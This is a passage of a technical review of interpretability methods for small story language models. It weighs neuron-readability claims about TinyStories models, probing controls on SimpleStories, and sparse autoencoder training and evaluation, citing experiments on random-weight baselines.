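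Eldan and Li have a good answer to the charge that they picked the neurons that suited them. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the model computes, so the numbering is arbitrary and taking the first two is as good as drawing two at random. Only neuron 54 was a deliberate choice. Without it, the score is three out of three for the small model and none out of two for GPT-2 XL.

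Five neurons are still too few to support a conclusion. The three from the small model were easy to name, and the two from GPT-2 XL were not. If the same five neurons were assigned to the models at random, three to the small model and two to GPT-2 XL, this split would occur one time in ten, because only one of the ten possible sets of three contains all the easy ones. Eldan and Li also knew which model each neuron came from when they judged it.

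Eldan and Li did not read the two models at comparable depths either. They chose the small model's second-to-last layer because, they say, most of the processing has happened by then and the last layer only predicts the next token. By that reasoning, they should have read GPT-2 XL at around layer 47, but they read it at layer 12 (one caption says 13), a quarter of the way up. It is unclear which model this favored. GPT-2 XL may have had the easier test, since *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, The Decoder's news report on OpenAI's project, says that neurons in later layers may be harder to explain.

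A more serious problem is that Eldan and Li examined GPT-2 XL only on children's stories. The model was trained on a broad collection of web pages, and if one of its neurons responds to software licenses or football scores, 20 stories about ponds and toy boxes will contain neither. The neuron's highest activations on those stories will be weak responses to whatever comes closest, and may well look random.

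Testing a neuron on unsuitable text can also make its role look simpler than it is. On TinyStories, the polysemantic neuron that Bricken and colleagues described would seem to respond only to dialogue, because the stories contain none of the other things it responds to. Story models largely avoid this problem, whether or not their neurons have simple roles, because the corpus contains everything they learned from.

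In the section that presents their findings, Eldan and Li call them "preliminary evidence" and say that much more work is needed. This is a better version to cite than their conclusion, where they write without qualification that the story models "have much higher interpretability than larger ones".

### Why a list of top examples can look meaningful

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a convincing list of a neuron's top examples may reflect the corpus more than the neuron. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four corpora through BERT and took its final-layer vector of 768 numbers for each sentence. They call each number a neuron, although it is a coordinate of the model's running vector, not a neuron inside an MLP.

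Among questions from Quora, the sentences with the highest values for coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the highest-scoring sentences began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have confidently mislabeled the coordinate.

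To measure how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Each set held the top sentences for a coordinate, the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mixture of all 768 coordinates), or sentences drawn at random. The annotators did not know which sets were drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
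|---|---|---|
| A single coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were real in that the top sentences resembled each other far more than random sentences do. But random directions produced patterns as often as coordinates did, so finding a pattern is not evidence that a coordinate has a role of its own. Across the four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per coordinate.

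Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of this to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors, so they form clusters. In any direction, the sentences furthest out tend to come from the same few clusters, so they share a subject. A different corpus occupies a different region of the space and has different clusters at its edge. The annotators also contributed, with one reporting about three times as many patterns per set as another.

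Some directions did track the same word in every corpus. In a stricter test, the team sorted the sentences in each corpus into five bands by a coordinate's activation and counted how often a given word appeared in each band. If the coordinate tracks the word, the word's frequency should rise or fall steadily through all five bands, which would happen by chance 1.7% of the time. In any one corpus, between 23% and 30% of the pairs of coordinate and word passed, but only 1.9% passed in all four. That is still well above the rate expected by chance across four corpora, but most pairs that passed in one corpus failed in at least one of the others.

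The BERT result may not carry over fully to story models. Because of the MLP's nonlinear function, its neurons are more likely to have individual roles than BERT's final coordinates are. Scoring random mixtures of neurons alongside individual neurons would test this. SimpleStories could serve as a second corpus for interpreting a TinyStories model. Its openings are more varied, so it should help identify neurons that only recognize a stock TinyStories phrase.

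### Scoring neurons by the hundred

Nobody can judge thousands of neurons consistently by eye. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the work in the OpenAI paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 reads the text examples that activate a neuron most and writes an explanation. A language model then uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a perfect explanation gets 1 and a useless one gets about 0.

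OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain every neuron of a GPT-2 model, which the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) identifies as GPT-2 XL, and scored the explanations. Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons of layer 10 and report that scores fall steeply as the explained model gets larger. This trend is the best independent support for Eldan and Li's claim that smaller models are easier to interpret, because it rests on many neurons and a fixed procedure. But a low score doesn't prove that a neuron has no clear role, because the explanation may be poor. OpenAI found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote.

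*Self-Ablating Transformers* applied the same method to every neuron of an ordinary eight-layer TinyStories model, as a baseline for its own design. GPT-4o mini wrote and scored the explanations, which averaged 0.41. This is higher than the 0.147 for GPT-2 XL, as Eldan and Li would expect. But the two scores are hard to compare, because the studies used different models to write the explanations and different texts to test them, and the GPT-2 XL score covers a single layer.

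Even a score of 0.41 means that the explanation accounts for only about 17% of the variation in a neuron's activation (0.41 squared). The same paper also replaces the tokens that activate a neuron with plausible alternatives and counts how many kinds of token still activate it. In the ordinary model, the count was six to eight, depending on the layer. Neurons as specific as the four in Eldan and Li's illustration may therefore be unusual.

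Korznikov and colleagues provide the most direct test of story-model neurons so far. They trained 35 five-layer models of width 256 on TinyStories, varying how many neurons each MLP had and how many could be active at once. For four of these models, they drew 100 neurons at random. GPT-4o mini described each neuron from its top examples, then had to sort 20 new examples into ten where the neuron was active and ten where it was silent. Guessing would sort half of the examples correctly. The active examples came from the whole range of activations, with stronger ones more likely to appear.

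| MLP design | Neurons per layer | Share sorted correctly | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Ordinary, usual width | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Ordinary, very wide | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, at most 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The model with the usual width is the closest to the ones that Eldan and Li released. Descriptions of its neurons predicted their behavior only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.605 where guessing would score 0.5. The score would be about the same if the descriptions were perfect for a fifth of the neurons and worthless for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a typical neuron in a story model has a clear role.

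The effect of width also fits poorly with Eldan and Li's suggestion that constraining a network's size makes it easier to understand. Here the narrowest MLP had the lowest score and the widest ordinary one had the highest, although the intervals for neighboring widths overlap. Superposition would explain this pattern. However, this experiment didn't vary the number of layers or the width of the residual stream, which are also measures of size.

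The sparse model shows that neurons in story models can be readable if the design forces them to be. At each token, the model sets all but the eight most active of a layer's 8,192 neurons to zero. Korznikov and colleagues examined 20 of these neurons by hand and could label all of them. One responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another to the moral at the end of a story and another to loud noises. But the sparse model needs a much wider MLP than the ordinary model, which reached the same loss with 1,024 neurons per layer.

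Another of their experiments suggests what the unreadable neurons are doing. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one layer of the sparse model, then measured how activity in one corresponded to activity in the other. A typical neuron in the imitation drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the sparse neurons. One neuron combined four unrelated tasks: predicting parts of the body after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". Anyone reading its top examples might see only one of these tasks and name the neuron after it. The imitation was trained only to copy the sparse layer, so an MLP trained on stories directly may mix its concepts differently.

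Large models are more readable than the GPT-2 XL comparison suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In a task that requires going from a city to its state and then to the state capital, small groups of neurons represented the steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer. Neurons can therefore be useful units in a large model, at least for an analyst who starts from a task and looks for the neurons that affect it. Picking two neurons and trying to work out what they do is much less promising.

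### What a fair comparison would need

Neither *Self-Ablating Transformers* nor Korznikov and colleagues scored a large model in the same way as their small ones, so Eldan and Li's comparison still needs a proper test. Such a test is difficult mainly because a TinyStories model differs from GPT-2 XL in both size and training text. If its neurons are easier to name, that could be because the model is small or because stories for young children contain simpler things to respond to.

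Separating the effects of model size and training text requires at least four models: a small and a large one trained on stories, and a small and a large one trained on web text. The small web model would write badly, but examining its neurons would still show whether size matters when the text is broad. The SimpleStories suite is an easy place to start studying size alone.

The neurons should be a random sample from every layer, or from layers at the same relative depth. With 100 neurons per model, Korznikov and colleagues' intervals extend about five points either side, so a few hundred would be enough to detect a moderate difference. Each model should be read on the kind of text it was trained on, and the web models on stories as well, to measure how much the choice of text affects the score. The explanations should come from one part of the text and the tests from another, with examples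 from the whole range of activations. The same judge should score all the models without knowing which model a neuron comes from.

Two controls would guard against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found. One is to score random mixtures of neurons in the same way, since a neuron's score means little if a random mixture scores as well. The other is to test each explanation on a neuron it wasn't written for. If "actions" scores nearly as well there, the explanation is too vague to be informative.

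The equivalent test for attention heads uses many passages instead of one. A fixed-distance head should attend the same distance back when the words change. A head that attends to characters should attend to "Amy" and "Ben" as much as to "Lucy" and "Tom".

Finally, the comparison should include ablation, to distinguish neurons that affect the model's output from those that are only easy to label. Ablation is much more practical in a small model. Ablating each neuron of the 1-million-parameter model in turn takes 2,048 runs over the test text, and each run takes very little compute. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and would need 307,200 runs, so a researcher would have to settle for a sample of its neurons.

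## Probing for story-level concepts, with controls

Probing starts from a concept and looks for it in the model's activations, whereas reading a neuron starts from the neuron and looks for a concept that fits it. A researcher chooses a concept, such as whether a story is about pirates, and runs many labeled stories through the model, keeping its weights fixed. The researcher then trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe labels new stories correctly, the activations contain information about pirates, even if no single neuron responds to them.

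Finke, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) explained in *Introducing SimpleStories* that they built the dataset partly to supply the labels that probing requires. Each story has four labels, taken from its prompt settings: theme, topic, style and narrative feature.

### From activations to a label

Finke and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream at the output of each layer. A story has one activation vector $a_t$ per token but only one topic, so they first pooled the vectors into a single story vector, $z = \sum_t w_t a_t$. They tried three ways of setting the weights:

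| Pooling | Weight of token $t$ in a story of $T$ tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $1/T$ | Poor |
| Weighted | $(a_t \cdot p)/T$ | Best by far |
| Softmax | $\exp(a_t \cdot p) / \sum_i \exp(a_i \cdot p)$ | Often fixed on a single token |

Here $p$ is a learned vector, and its dot product with a token's activation scores how useful that token is. Suppose a story has 250 tokens, in which "pirate" scores 8, four nautical words score 5 each and the rest score 0. Averaging gives the five useful tokens only 2% of the total weight between them, so the other 245 mostly determine the result. Softmax gives "pirate" 78%, because exponentiating exaggerates the gap between 8 and 5. Weighted pooling gives "pirate" 29%, splits the other 71% among the nautical words and gives the remaining tokens no weight. Finke and colleagues say a similar effect probably explains why averaging did poorly.

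A linear classifier then uses the story vector to score each option, such as each of the 48 topics, and predicts the one with the highest score. Finke and colleagues trained the probes on 262,144 stories. Other training setups generally reached the same accuracy but took longer.

Although the classifier is linear, the probe as a whole is not, because weighted pooling multiplies each activation by a number computed from that same activation. Doubling the activations would therefore quadruple the story vector. If the probe succeeds, it shows that a simple function can recover the topic, but not that each topic has its own direction in the residual stream. A probe with average pooling would test that more directly.

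### What the probes recovered

The probes are compared with how well GPT-4o-mini recovers the same labels from the text. The chance level in the table is one divided by the number of options, which assumes that all options are equally common.

| Label | Options | Chance | GPT-4o-mini's accuracy | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 48 | 2.1% | 49% | 24 |
| Theme | 63 | 1.6% | 22.5% | 14 |
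| Narrative feature | 26 | 3.8% | 15.5% | 4 |
| Style | 23 | 4.3% | 14.5% | 3 |

With 200 stories, these accuracies are uncertain by five to seven percentage points either way, so the last two rows are too close to rank. Finke and colleagues consider the scores a lower bound on the quality of the labels, because they did not try to find a better prompt.

The probes beat GPT-4o-mini by a significant margin on every model except the smallest. This isn't evidence that a story model understands stories better than GPT-4o-mini does, because the probes learned from about 5,500 labeled examples per topic, while GPT-4o-mini received only the list of options. A probe can also learn to rely on a phrase that prompts for "noir" tend to produce, even if no reader would call that phrase noir.

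The way the corpus was made may give the probes another advantage. One prompt often produced several stories, up to a dozen variations on an idea, all with the same labels. If a batch is split between the probe's training and test sets, the probe can predict a test story's label from its similarity to the training stories in that batch. Finke and colleagues don't report keeping each batch within one set, which anyone repeating the experiment should do.

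Finke and colleagues report accuracy by layer and model, relative to the best probe. The best results consistently came from layer 6 of the ten-layer 30M model. In the 30M and 35M models, accuracy near the first layers was about 30% lower. They conclude that these models learned to detect the labels internally, since the labels are harder to read close to the tokens. That fits the result, but probes near the first layers still reached about 70% of the best accuracy, as one would expect for a topic like "dinosaurs", even though activations there mostly reflect individual words.

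The 1.25M model often reached only half of the best accuracy. It may represent the labels less well, but its residual stream also has only 128 entries, a quarter as many as the 30M model's, so its probe has less to work with. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect test questions in a model's training data, points out that failing to decode a property is weak evidence that it is absent. The failure shows only that this kind of probe can't find the property at this point in the network.

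### Probes on models with random weights

A probe trained on a quarter of a million stories can learn a lot by itself. To measure how much, Finke and colleagues reinitialized the 35M model with random weights and trained new probes on it. These probes still reached about 40% of the accuracy of probes on the trained model.

A random network has learned nothing about stories, but its activations still contain information about the words in the text. Each token gets its own embedding vector, which the residual stream carries through the layers with some random additions. The pooled story vector therefore depends on which words the story contains, and the probe can learn which patterns in it are associated with pirates. The 40% measures what the probe can extract from the words when the model is untrained. The trained model scores much higher, so the probe and the words can't account for the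 whole result.

Finke and colleagues also reinitialized only the attention heads. The embeddings and MLPs kept their trained weights, but the model lost its learned ways of moving information between tokens. Probes on this model kept 50 to 80% of the accuracy they reached on the fully trained model. Most of what the probes read is therefore available from words processed more or less separately, and at most 20 to 50% depends on the trained attention. Even this range may overstate the role of trained attention, because the random heads also add noise that the trained MLPs never learned to handle.

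Suppose a probe identifies the topic of 60% of stories, where chance is 2%. By these proportions, a probe on a fully random model would get 24%, and one on a model with random attention would get 30 to 48%. The model's trained use of context could then account for at most 12 to 30 percentage points. Without these controls, a reader might credit the full 60% to the model's understanding of the story.

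Much larger models have the same problem. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed Pythia models, a public suite with copies saved throughout training, including before the first training step. On three sets of two-choice questions about numbers, probes on the untrained copies scored 0.86 to 0.89. The probes probably learned a value for each number from its token, since the same numbers appeared in the probes' training and test questions. *Learning to Read Out* therefore doesn't treat high scores on these questions as evidence that the model encodes the comparison.

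The control's score also depends on the model, but Finke and colleagues report it only for the 35M model. Testing random versions of all five models would show how much of the 1.25M model's disadvantage comes from its narrow residual stream.

### Controls that would narrow it down further

Finke and colleagues also added noise to the activations while training the probes. Moderate noise lowered accuracy by only a few percent, which they take as a sign that the probes are unlikely to be spurious. The result shows that the probes don't depend on tiny details of the activations. But a probe that only detects the word "pirate" would also tolerate noise, so the test can't show whether a probe has found a concept or just the words that go with it.

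A better control is a classifier trained only on the text, without access to the model. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained one on short character sequences and compared it with probes on the model's hidden states. For SimpleStories, the equivalent is to count how often each of the 4,096 tokens occurs in a story and fit a linear classifier to the counts, using the same 262,144 stories. If this classifier identifies topics as well as the best probe, there is little reason to conclude that the model computed anything about the topic beyond which words occur. Style and narrative feature are more interesting targets because no fixed set of words marks a flashback or an unreliable narrator, but GPT-4o-mini had the most trouble recovering those labels.

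Another control is to train the probe on a task it can solve only by memorizing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced these control tasks and a measure called selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When labeling parts of speech, a probe on one layer of the language model ELMo was about as accurate as a probe on a random representation, but its selectivity was much higher because it relied less on memorizing.

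A control task for SimpleStories could assign each prompt a random topic and use it as the label for every story in that prompt's batch. Because the labels are unrelated to the text, a probe could beat chance on new stories only by matching them to training stories from the same prompt. Its accuracy above chance would measure the batch problem directly.

### Readable and used

None of these controls can show whether the model uses the information a probe detects. A story model might represent the topic clearly and still choose each next word based only on the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give an example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can probably predict many of its future tokens, but the model doesn't need a plan to produce them.

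*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes models trained on a control dataset where a linguistic property was useless for the task. Probes detected the property about as well in these models as in models trained on the main dataset, so a model can retain information that its task doesn't require. A similar experiment with story models would take little compute. For example, a model trained only on stories about gardens doesn't need to distinguish pirates from dinosaurs. If probes separate those topics nearly as well in that model as in the ordinary one, their success in the ordinary model is weak evidence that it uses the distinction.

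The more direct test is to change the information inside the model and watch the output. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) did this with transformers that predict sequences produced by interacting agents. It used probes to find how the model represented each agent's beliefs, then replaced those representations with ones from a different sequence. The model's predictions then fit the other sequence almost as well as its normal predictions fit the original. Partial replacement produced predictions in between. This is very clear evidence that the model uses these representations, although the sequences are much simpler than stories.

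An accurate probe can still fail a control test. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) probed six Pythia models at eight points in training. From step 1,000 on, the probes separated the two classes almost perfectly in every model. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and compared its effect on the answer with that of random directions. The effects were indistinguishable in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. Compared with random directions, the probe's direction was harmful in four combinations and helpful in one.

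Xun's result shows that a good direction for reading a variable is often a poor one for changing behavior. The models may still use the variable along a different direction, so the result doesn't show that they ignore it. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that the choice of direction can matter a lot. It tested interventions meant to make language models treat false statements as true, scored from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success). In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from an ordinary trained probe scored 0.13, while the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones scored 0.77. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58. If an intervention with a probe's own direction fails, it is therefore worth repeating with the difference of averages.

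### Testing whether a story model uses the topic

Published work on stories comes close to the experiment needed for SimpleStories. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains models on TinyStories and uses linear probes on their frozen activations to predict up to 20 tokens ahead, which measures what can be read from those activations. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) has a fuller design. It collects 500 stories from each of four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters and probes the models' activations for later events. It then compares the probes with predictors that see only the text, and uses the probes to steer the models.

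*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) shows that a general-purpose model uses story-related information. The study ablated 2,529 narrative latents, which are units of sparse autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B. The model's score on choosing the right ending for English stories fell by 11.6 points from 82.7, compared with a fall of 2.6 points when random latents were ablated. Ablating the narrative latents lowered the score on a test of elementary science questions by only 0.5 points, so the damage wasn't general.

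For a model trained only on stories, an equivalent test of the SimpleStories labels still seems to be missing. It would be cheap to run on the 30M model:

1. At layer 6, average the activations over many pirate stories, subtract the average over stories on other topics, and scale the result to length one. Call this direction $w$.
2. Take openings that suit several topics, such as "The children ran down to the water and saw a". Add a multiple of $w$ to the activation at every token, let the later layers run as usual, and record how the probabilities of "ship" and "duck" change.
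3. In real pirate stories, remove the direction instead, by replacing each activation $h$ with $h - (w \cdot h)w$. Measure how much the loss rises on pirate words and on all other words.
4. Repeat both interventions with random directions of the same length and with the direction for another topic.

*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) applied the same removal formula to models trained on simple formal languages, also with random directions as a control. However, it passed the changed activations straight to the output without rerunning the later layers. A test of a story's topic should rerun those layers, because they may be where the model turns "this is a pirate story" into a preference for particular words.

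Adding the direction shows whether the topic can influence the output, and removing it shows whether the model depends on it in normal use. If only the addition works, the direction may simply be raising the probability of the word "ship". Hanna and Ameisen checked for this kind of shortcut in the Qwen-3 models. Strengthening the internal representation of a planned word, such as "accountant", made the models much more likely to write "an" before it. The effect was much weaker when they froze the models' other internal units, so that the representation could act on the output only directly. The same check on a story model would show whether later layers use the topic.

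## Training a sparse autoencoder on a story model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, unlike a probe, which can find only concepts that a researcher has named and labeled. Researchers train the SAE to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at each token. They hope this separates the concepts that neurons mix. They then interpret the SAE's units, called latents, the same way they interpret neurons.

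### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE takes the activation vector $a$ at a single token and tries to return the same vector. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, write the standard version in two steps, here with $f$ for the latents' activations:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e) \qquad \hat{a} = D^\top f + b_d$$

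The encoder computes one number per latent, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Each latent has its own direction, which is a row of $D$. The decoder multiplies each direction by the latent's activation, adds up the results and adds a fixed offset $b_d$. Training minimizes

$$L = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \phi \|f\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is a penalty equal to the sum of the latents' activations, multiplied by a coefficient $\phi$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\phi$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. Every direction in $D$ is constrained to length one. Without this constraint, training could halve every activation and double every direction, which would lower the penalty without reducing the number of active latents.

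Suppose an SAE has three latents and uses the arrows for "dog", "rain" and "birthday" from the start of this report as both encoder weights and decoder directions, with no biases. Its latents then match the readouts in that example. The SAE perfectly reconstructs a scene with only a dog. For a dog in the rain, the "dog" and "rain" latents are each active at half strength, so the reconstruction is $(0.25, 0.43)$ instead of the stored vector $(0.5, 0.87)$.

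No choice of encoder weights would fix this. The "dog" latent would have to equal 1 for a dog alone, a dog with rain and a dog with a birthday. Those three vectors don't lie on one line, so a weighted sum that equals 1 at all three equals 1 everywhere, even for rain alone. An encoder this simple therefore can't fully undo superposition, even when the dictionary is exactly right. In a space with more dimensions, directions overlap less and the errors are smaller.

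The penalty also makes activations too small. For a dog alone, the activation $f$ that minimizes $(1-f)^2 + \phi f$ is $f = 1 - \phi/2$. With $\phi = 0.2$, the latent gives 0.9 where the true value is 1. Braun and colleagues list this systematic undershooting, called shrinkage, among the known faults of SAEs. Penalizing the number of active latents instead would avoid it, but that number doesn't respond to small changes in the weights, so it provides no useful gradient for training. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher directly sets how many can be active.

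### A training run, step by step

The documentation for SAELens, a software library for training sparse autoencoders, uses the one-layer TinyStories model, which has a width of 1,024, as its example. The settings below come from Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, except the length of the run, which comes from an older copy of it.

1. Choose a site. The example uses the MLP's output, a vector of 1,024 numbers per token. The residual stream and the neurons inside the MLP are other common choices.
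2. Collect activations. The library runs stories through the model in stretches of 256 tokens, with the model's weights fixed, and stores the vector at every token.
3. Set the dictionary size. The example has 16 latents for each input number, or 16,384 in all.
4. Set the sparsity. The coefficient on the penalty is 5, and it rises to that value over the first 1,500 steps, so that latents have time to become useful before the full penalty applies.
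5. Train for 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each, or about 123 million tokens. The learning rate is 0.00005 and falls during the last 6,000 steps.
6. Check the reconstruction, then read the latents.

This SAE has about 33.6 million weights in its two matrices, nearly three times as many as the layer it is used to interpret. It helps only because few of its latents are active at any one token, so an analyst can examine just those.

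The length of the text in step 2 matters. Braun and colleagues cite an earlier result in which latents trained on texts of one length failed on longer texts. This is less of a concern for TinyStories than for web pages, since a story usually fits into 256 tokens.

There is no established way to choose the dictionary size. The published SAEs in this section have between 8 and 64 latents per input dimension. A larger dictionary can represent rarer concepts, but it gives the analyst more latents to read and can develop faults such as feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates instead of a general one on some inputs that fit both.

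### Checking the reconstruction

Researchers usually measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on a token. A lower L0 means fewer latents to explain at each token, but usually a worse reconstruction. This makes a single SAE hard to judge, so researchers train several with different penalties and plot L0 against the damage to the model's performance. L0 should also be well below the number of inputs to the SAE. Braun and colleagues kept L0 at or below 300 when comparing SAEs for a residual stream of 768 numbers. The residual stream of TinyStories-1M has only 64 numbers, so an SAE with an L0 of 50 would hardly simplify it.

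A latent counts as dead if it never activates in a fixed amount of text, which for Braun and colleagues is 500,000 tokens. A working latent for a word that appears once in two million tokens will therefore probably count as dead. Dead latents take up computing time and contribute nothing. Still, having few living latents is a good sign if the reconstruction is accurate, because there are fewer to explain.

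The squared error says little about whether the SAE has kept what the model needs. To find out, researchers put the reconstruction $\hat{a}$ in place of $a$, let the rest of the model run, and measure the loss on the next token. They often compare this with the loss after replacing $a$ with zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

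The result is 1 if the model does as well with the SAE as without it, and 0 if using the SAE is no better than deleting the activations it reconstructs.

This percentage depends heavily on where the SAE is applied. Suppose an SAE raises the loss by 0.4. If it is applied to an MLP whose deletion raises the loss by 1.6, it recovers 75%. If it is applied to the residual stream halfway up the model, deletion removes nearly everything the model has computed and might raise the loss by 8, so the same 0.4 counts as 95% recovered even though the predictions are equally bad. Reporting the rise in loss as well avoids this problem.

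### Neuron 703

Anders (2024), in *How polysemantic can one neuron be?*, applied these checks to the two-layer TinyStories model with a nominal 33 million parameters. Lovis Heindrich and Lucia Quirke had trained the SAE, which has 32,768 latents and takes the neuron activations of the second layer's MLP as input. About 30 latents are active per token, so the average latent is active on about one token in 1,100. But a few are active almost all the time, and many are active once in 1,000 or 10,000 tokens.

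On average, the SAE raised the model's loss by about 25%, and replacing the MLP's activations with zeros raised it by about 115%. The SAE therefore recovered $1 - 25/115$, or about 78%, of the loss. Anders measured these increases on only a few stories, so the figure is rough.

Even if we take the 78% at face value, an explanation built from these latents would describe a noticeably worse model than the one Anders downloaded. Anders doesn't give the original loss, but if it was about 1.5, the SAE raises it to about 1.9, and the typical probability of the right token falls from 22% to 15%. That increase in loss is over 40% of the gap that Eldan and Li found between eight-layer models of width 64 and width 512.

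Anders then asked how the latents align with individual neurons. Each latent's direction is a list of numbers, one per neuron. Squaring each number and dividing by the sum of the squares gives the share of the direction that lies on that neuron. The neuron with the largest share is the latent's closest neuron. Neuron 703 was the closest neuron to 475 latents.

If this MLP has the usual width, it has 4,096 neurons, so the average neuron is the closest one to eight of the 32,768 latents. Neuron 703 is the closest to about sixty times that many. Chance can't explain this gap, because if each latent were matched to a neuron at random, hardly any neuron would get more than 25.

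A latent's closest neuron is the one with the largest share of its direction, but that share can be tiny. In a random direction across 4,096 neurons, the largest share would be around a third of one percent, so many of the 475 latents may involve neuron 703 only slightly. One possible reason they involve it at all is the scale of its activations. The squared error gives the most weight to neurons whose activations vary most, so a neuron whose activations vary unusually widely would pull many latents' directions slightly toward itself. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before training the SAE would test this.

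Anders ran about 1.8 million tokens through the model, collected the top ten examples for each latent, and labeled about 150 of the 475. Some latents respond to "Once upon a time" and others to "The moral of the story". Some respond to happiness or excitement and raise the probability of an exclamation mark, some to verbs ending in "-ing", and some to different objects in a fixed context.

Neuron 703 is a problem for Eldan and Li's claim that small models have readable neurons, because a handful of top examples would probably show only one of its patterns. But Anders chose it because it was extreme, so it doesn't show what the other 4,095 neurons are like. The average of eight latents per neuron doesn't show that either, because it only reflects the size of the dictionary. Doubling the number of latents would raise the average to sixteen without changing the model.

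Most of the latents Anders looked at had less than half of their direction on their ten closest neurons. Some were concentrated on one neuron or a few, but these were all fairly common, active on at least one token in 1,000. Perhaps a few very frequent patterns, such as pronouns at the start of a sentence, have their own neurons, and everything rarer is spread across many. That would explain why Eldan and Li found neurons that were easy to name while Korznikov and colleagues' random sample scored close to chance.

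For neuron 703, Anders had little trouble labeling the latents with the largest activations, few of which had much of their direction on the neuron. Latents with a significant share of their direction on it were harder to interpret. If neurons were natural units of meaning, we would expect latents that lie mostly on one neuron to be the easiest to interpret. Anders calls this difference a very qualitative impression, and it may be due to how strongly the two groups activate. A fair comparison would match the latents for activation strength and hide the neuron shares from whoever writes the labels.

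### The same test on a random network

Anders also reports that, for a while, a bug in his code fed the first layer's MLP activations into the SAE, which Heindrich and Quirke had trained on the second layer. The top examples still sometimes looked interpretable, for instance because they all contained a line break in a similar context. He wonders whether layers store concepts in similar directions. It is also possible that almost any direction in a language model's activations will pick out similar-looking texts, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with random directions in BERT.

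The way to separate these explanations is to train an SAE on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 32 active latents per token and 64 latents for each input number, on 100 million tokens of web text. Besides the trained models, they used four variants:

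| Variant | What is random |
|---|---|
| Initial model | All weights, as they were before training |
| Re-randomized | All weights, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | Everything but the embedding and unembedding |
| Noise control | The embedding, which gives a token a new random vector each time it occurs |

The noise control keeps the trained weights but removes the link between each token and its vector, so its latents should be impossible to explain.

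Each SAE was scored on 100 randomly chosen latents. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from the examples that activated it most strongly. Llama was then given texts with certain tokens marked and judged from the explanation whether those tokens were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the probability that Llama ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

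In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The trained and random networks were also closer to each other in reconstruction quality than either was to the control. So an SAE can reconstruct a random network's activations quite well and produce latents with good explanations, even though the network hasn't learned anything.

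Heap and colleagues mainly suggest that the readable structure comes from the text, as it did for the probes on the randomized story model. Suppose a token's vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions are now the columns of $WD$, but $z$ is unchanged and still sparse, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also saw signs that a random MLP makes its input sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

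The latents did differ in a way the scores didn't capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low, because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. Explanations of such latents score high because a simple description, such as "the word 'princess'", is easy to write and predicts the activation well.

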